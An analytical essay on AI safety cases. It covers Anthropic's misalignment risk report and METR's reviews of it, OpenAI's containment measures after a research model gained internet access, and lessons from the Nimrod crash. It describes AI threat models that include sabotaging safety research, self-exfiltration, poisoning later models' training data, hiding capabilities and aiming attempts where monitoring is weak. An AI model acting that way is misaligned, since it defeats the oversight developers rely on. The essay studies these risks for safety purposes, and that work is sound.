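The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars in December 2024. Developers who follow it build an assurance argument, which is essentially the part of a safety case that concerns the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before a full standard, and following it is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it.

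The European space industry's standards body, ECSS, published a handbook on machine learning in November 2024. ECSS handbooks are guidance, so a supplier has to follow this one only if a contract makes it binding.

Keeping proof optional seems right for now. If EASA required a proof of every safety property, manufacturers could use only small networks whose properties people can define, which would exclude nearly every image-recognition component. But when proof is optional, manufacturers have little reason to use it even where it would work, such as for a small collision-avoidance network.

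### Anthropic's argument about its own models

A safety case for a language model is hard to write because developers can't list everything the model might do, and the accident they fear may never have happened anywhere. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) nevertheless proposed that companies developing the most capable models should write safety cases, and that governments should support outside reviewers and consider using the documents to check compliance with future rules. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about such safety cases "nascent".

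Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest in publishing arguments of this kind with outside reviews. It began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), which concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a much more detailed argument. One part concerns misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It covers the models that Anthropic had by 15 July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers or corrupting the training data of later models. It then argues for eight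 claims, which in shortened form are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight without being noticed.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations is unlikely to do much harm.
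5. Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. The list of eight ways is good enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Much of this depends on the first claim, that there probably isn't any severe misalignment because Anthropic hasn't seen any. That inference is good only if Anthropic would have seen severe misalignment if it existed. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% probability that a model is severely misaligned. Finding nothing lowers that to about 1% if Anthropic's tests would expose such a model nine times in ten, but only to about 8% if they would expose it twice in ten.

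The support for claim 3 has a related weakness. Anthropic offers four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models, an examination of how it trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment tests. Each reason alone makes unnoticed misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they are supposed to make it "very unlikely". Four independent reasons could support that conclusion, but if a model could hide its aims, both the experience with earlier models and the test results could be misleading in the same way.

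Claim 5 relies on repetition, because a misaligned model would probably act harmfully more than once and Anthropic has to catch it only once. If monitoring has an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. The assumption fails if the model learns where the monitoring is weak and makes all ten attempts there.

Anthropic is fairly open about such problems. It acknowledges as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. It also states that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. That is an unanswered rebuttal to claim 2, and it is good that the document discloses it.

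### What METR accepted

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but for different reasons, as the table shows.

| Step in the argument | METR's view |
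|---|---|
| The models' capabilities are too limited for a catastrophe to be likely | Accepted, and the main reason for agreeing |
| The evidence shows that the models are not misaligned | "Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| Monitoring would catch harmful behaviour | Weaker than the public evidence suggests |
| Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk | Not confident |

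The third verdict came from examples that appear only in Anthropic's internal version of the report. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

The verdicts matter more than the shared conclusion because the step METR accepted, that the models' capabilities are limited, will stop being true as models improve. That step can support a judgment of low risk for now, but it doesn't show that the safeguards work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already given limited capabilities as part of the reason for judging the risk low. A year later, with far more capable models, the evidence about alignment and safeguards still could not replace that reason.

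In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The main dispute was again about how sensitive the tests were, and METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence Anthropic described, but not whether Anthropic had described it correctly.

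### A true conclusion with a poor argument

An earlier METR review shows most clearly that a conclusion and the argument for it can differ in soundness. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the evidence, which was mainly a survey of 16 staff members about what the model could do.

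METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions with poor calibration. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 employees had answered "no" and were a random sample of the staff, up to 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The survey also measured what employees believe about the model rather than what it can do.

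METR also found that Anthropic had considered the danger from a model that fully automates research, but had not rebutted the possibility that a model could create the same danger earlier by greatly speeding research up.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any reports that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic planned to revise the public version in response. A reviewer asked only whether the risk was low would have said yes in both cases, without prompting any improvements.

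### OpenAI's safety cases

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run that uses reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and how they investigate incidents of misalignment.

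According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These are promising claims for a safety case because people can check them. An engineer can test the precise claim "The system stops all output within 35 seconds" by issuing 1,000 halt orders and timing each response. Nobody knows how to thoroughly test a vaguer claim such as "The model is aligned." OpenAI is taking the same approach as designers of runtime assurance, who prove properties of the fallback controller rather than the network. But the halt order comes only after someone has noticed a problem,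 so the 35-second figure is useful only with evidence that the monitoring works.

OpenAI's scheme also moves the safety case earlier. AMLAS follows a component from requirements to deployment, and the company decides at the end whether to put it in a car. A language model can do harm during training, as the September incident showed, so a safety case that is ready only at release would come too late.

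### Authors who know the answer they want

The people who write a safety case usually want to deploy the system, and they may look for reasons to call it safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made this objection in 2011, arguing that people find what they set out to find, so they should try to show that a system is unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, a year after its operators and manufacturer had completed a safety case for the type. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this and missed the design fault that probably caused the fire. An independent adviser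 also approved the work without checking it properly.

One reply is that a regulator could refuse any safety case that doesn't list the strongest reasons for doubting it, along with the authors' answers. This would help with doubts the authors have thought of, but it would not have helped Anthropic with the possibility that research could speed up before full automation, which METR had to point out.

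So outside reviewers are the more important remedy, as long as they do more than the Nimrod's adviser did. METR's record on this is mixed. It has criticised Anthropic's arguments severely, but in all five of its reviews of these risk reports from October 2025 to November 2026 it agreed that the risk was low. This could be because the risk really was low or because METR is a lenient reviewer, and we can't tell which from the five verdicts alone.

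### Putting numbers on claims

Some engineers want to assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and calculate the probability of the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion requires all 20 claims in a case to be true, and each is assigned a probability of 95%. If the claims are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is 36%. If they are always all true or all false together, it is 95%. In the worst case, where no two claims are ever false together, it is zero. The result depends almost entirely on how the claims are related, which nobody has measured.

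A figure such as 95% confidence in a safety case often has no basis. It has a definite meaning for a test on a random sample, but for a claim like "the threat list is good enough" it only reflects how confident somebody feels. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating such confidence in 2017. They found that proponents usually supported a method with one example in which it gave a plausible answer, and showed that the methods could also give implausible ones.

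Anthropic mostly uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of numerical probabilities. This avoids false precision, but readers can't check whether two events rated "unlikely" and two rated "somewhat unlikely" together justify a rating of "very unlikely". It seems best to give numbers for claims that rest on counting, use words for the rest, and not calculate a total. Writers of a safety case could still say which claims would fail together.

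### Evidence that the public cannot see

A company has good reasons to keep some evidence secret. A detailed account of weak spots in its monitoring would help an attacker, or a misaligned model later trained on it. But a safety case is supposed to persuade people who don't already trust its authors, and they can't assess evidence they can't see.

METR published two more documents about Anthropic on 5 November, after an assessment with much greater access to internal information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR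 had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help its competitors.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and to say whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a sensible compromise, because readers who can't check a finding still know which parts they are taking on trust. The compromise works less well when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently.

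The formal terms of the October review were worse, because Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But even an unused veto can lead reviewers to soften what they write in order to be published.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw, and is too close to the people it reviews. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Accountants with such ties would probably have to decline an audit. Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared resident AI evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

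Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, which has legal powers. METR can only publish, and so far only on terms the company has agreed to. But it seems too strong to conclude that METR is no meaningful check. Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted to read that its evidence was far from adequate, or that it had plausibly crossed its own threshold, and the public would not know about either finding without METR.

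OpenAI's arrangements address some of these complaints. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company. The protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, a procedure for disputes and rules on publication. Having four assessors also makes it less likely that one group's habits or friendships decide the result, although all four come from the same small field and may miss the same problems. The assessors still have no power to stop a release. Only a government could do that, so the proposal in *Safety cases for frontier AI* to use safety cases for checking compliance with the law would change more than any protocol.

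### Whether safety cases make anything safer

There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain began to require them for offshore oil installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But operators also changed their equipment and procedures after the disaster, and a new regulator took over, so nobody can attribute later improvements to the safety cases alone. A fair trial would compare accident rates at similar companies with and without safety cases, but aviation and nuclear power have no such groups to compare and too few accidents to measure a difference.

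The existing evidence is about faults in safety arguments, not about accidents. Cheng and colleagues found a missing premise when they formalised their argument, and METR found a miscounted answer and an overlooked danger in Anthropic's. They could find these faults because the arguments were written down. The Nimrod's operators also had a written argument, but nobody read it closely enough.

For language models, researchers could run a more direct experiment. One team would secretly train some models to misbehave and leave others alone. A second team, not knowing which models were sabotaged, would write a safety case for every model, and outside reviewers would accept or reject each one. The share of sabotaged models that the reviewers accepted would measure how reliable their approval is, at least for the kinds of sabotage the first team thought of.
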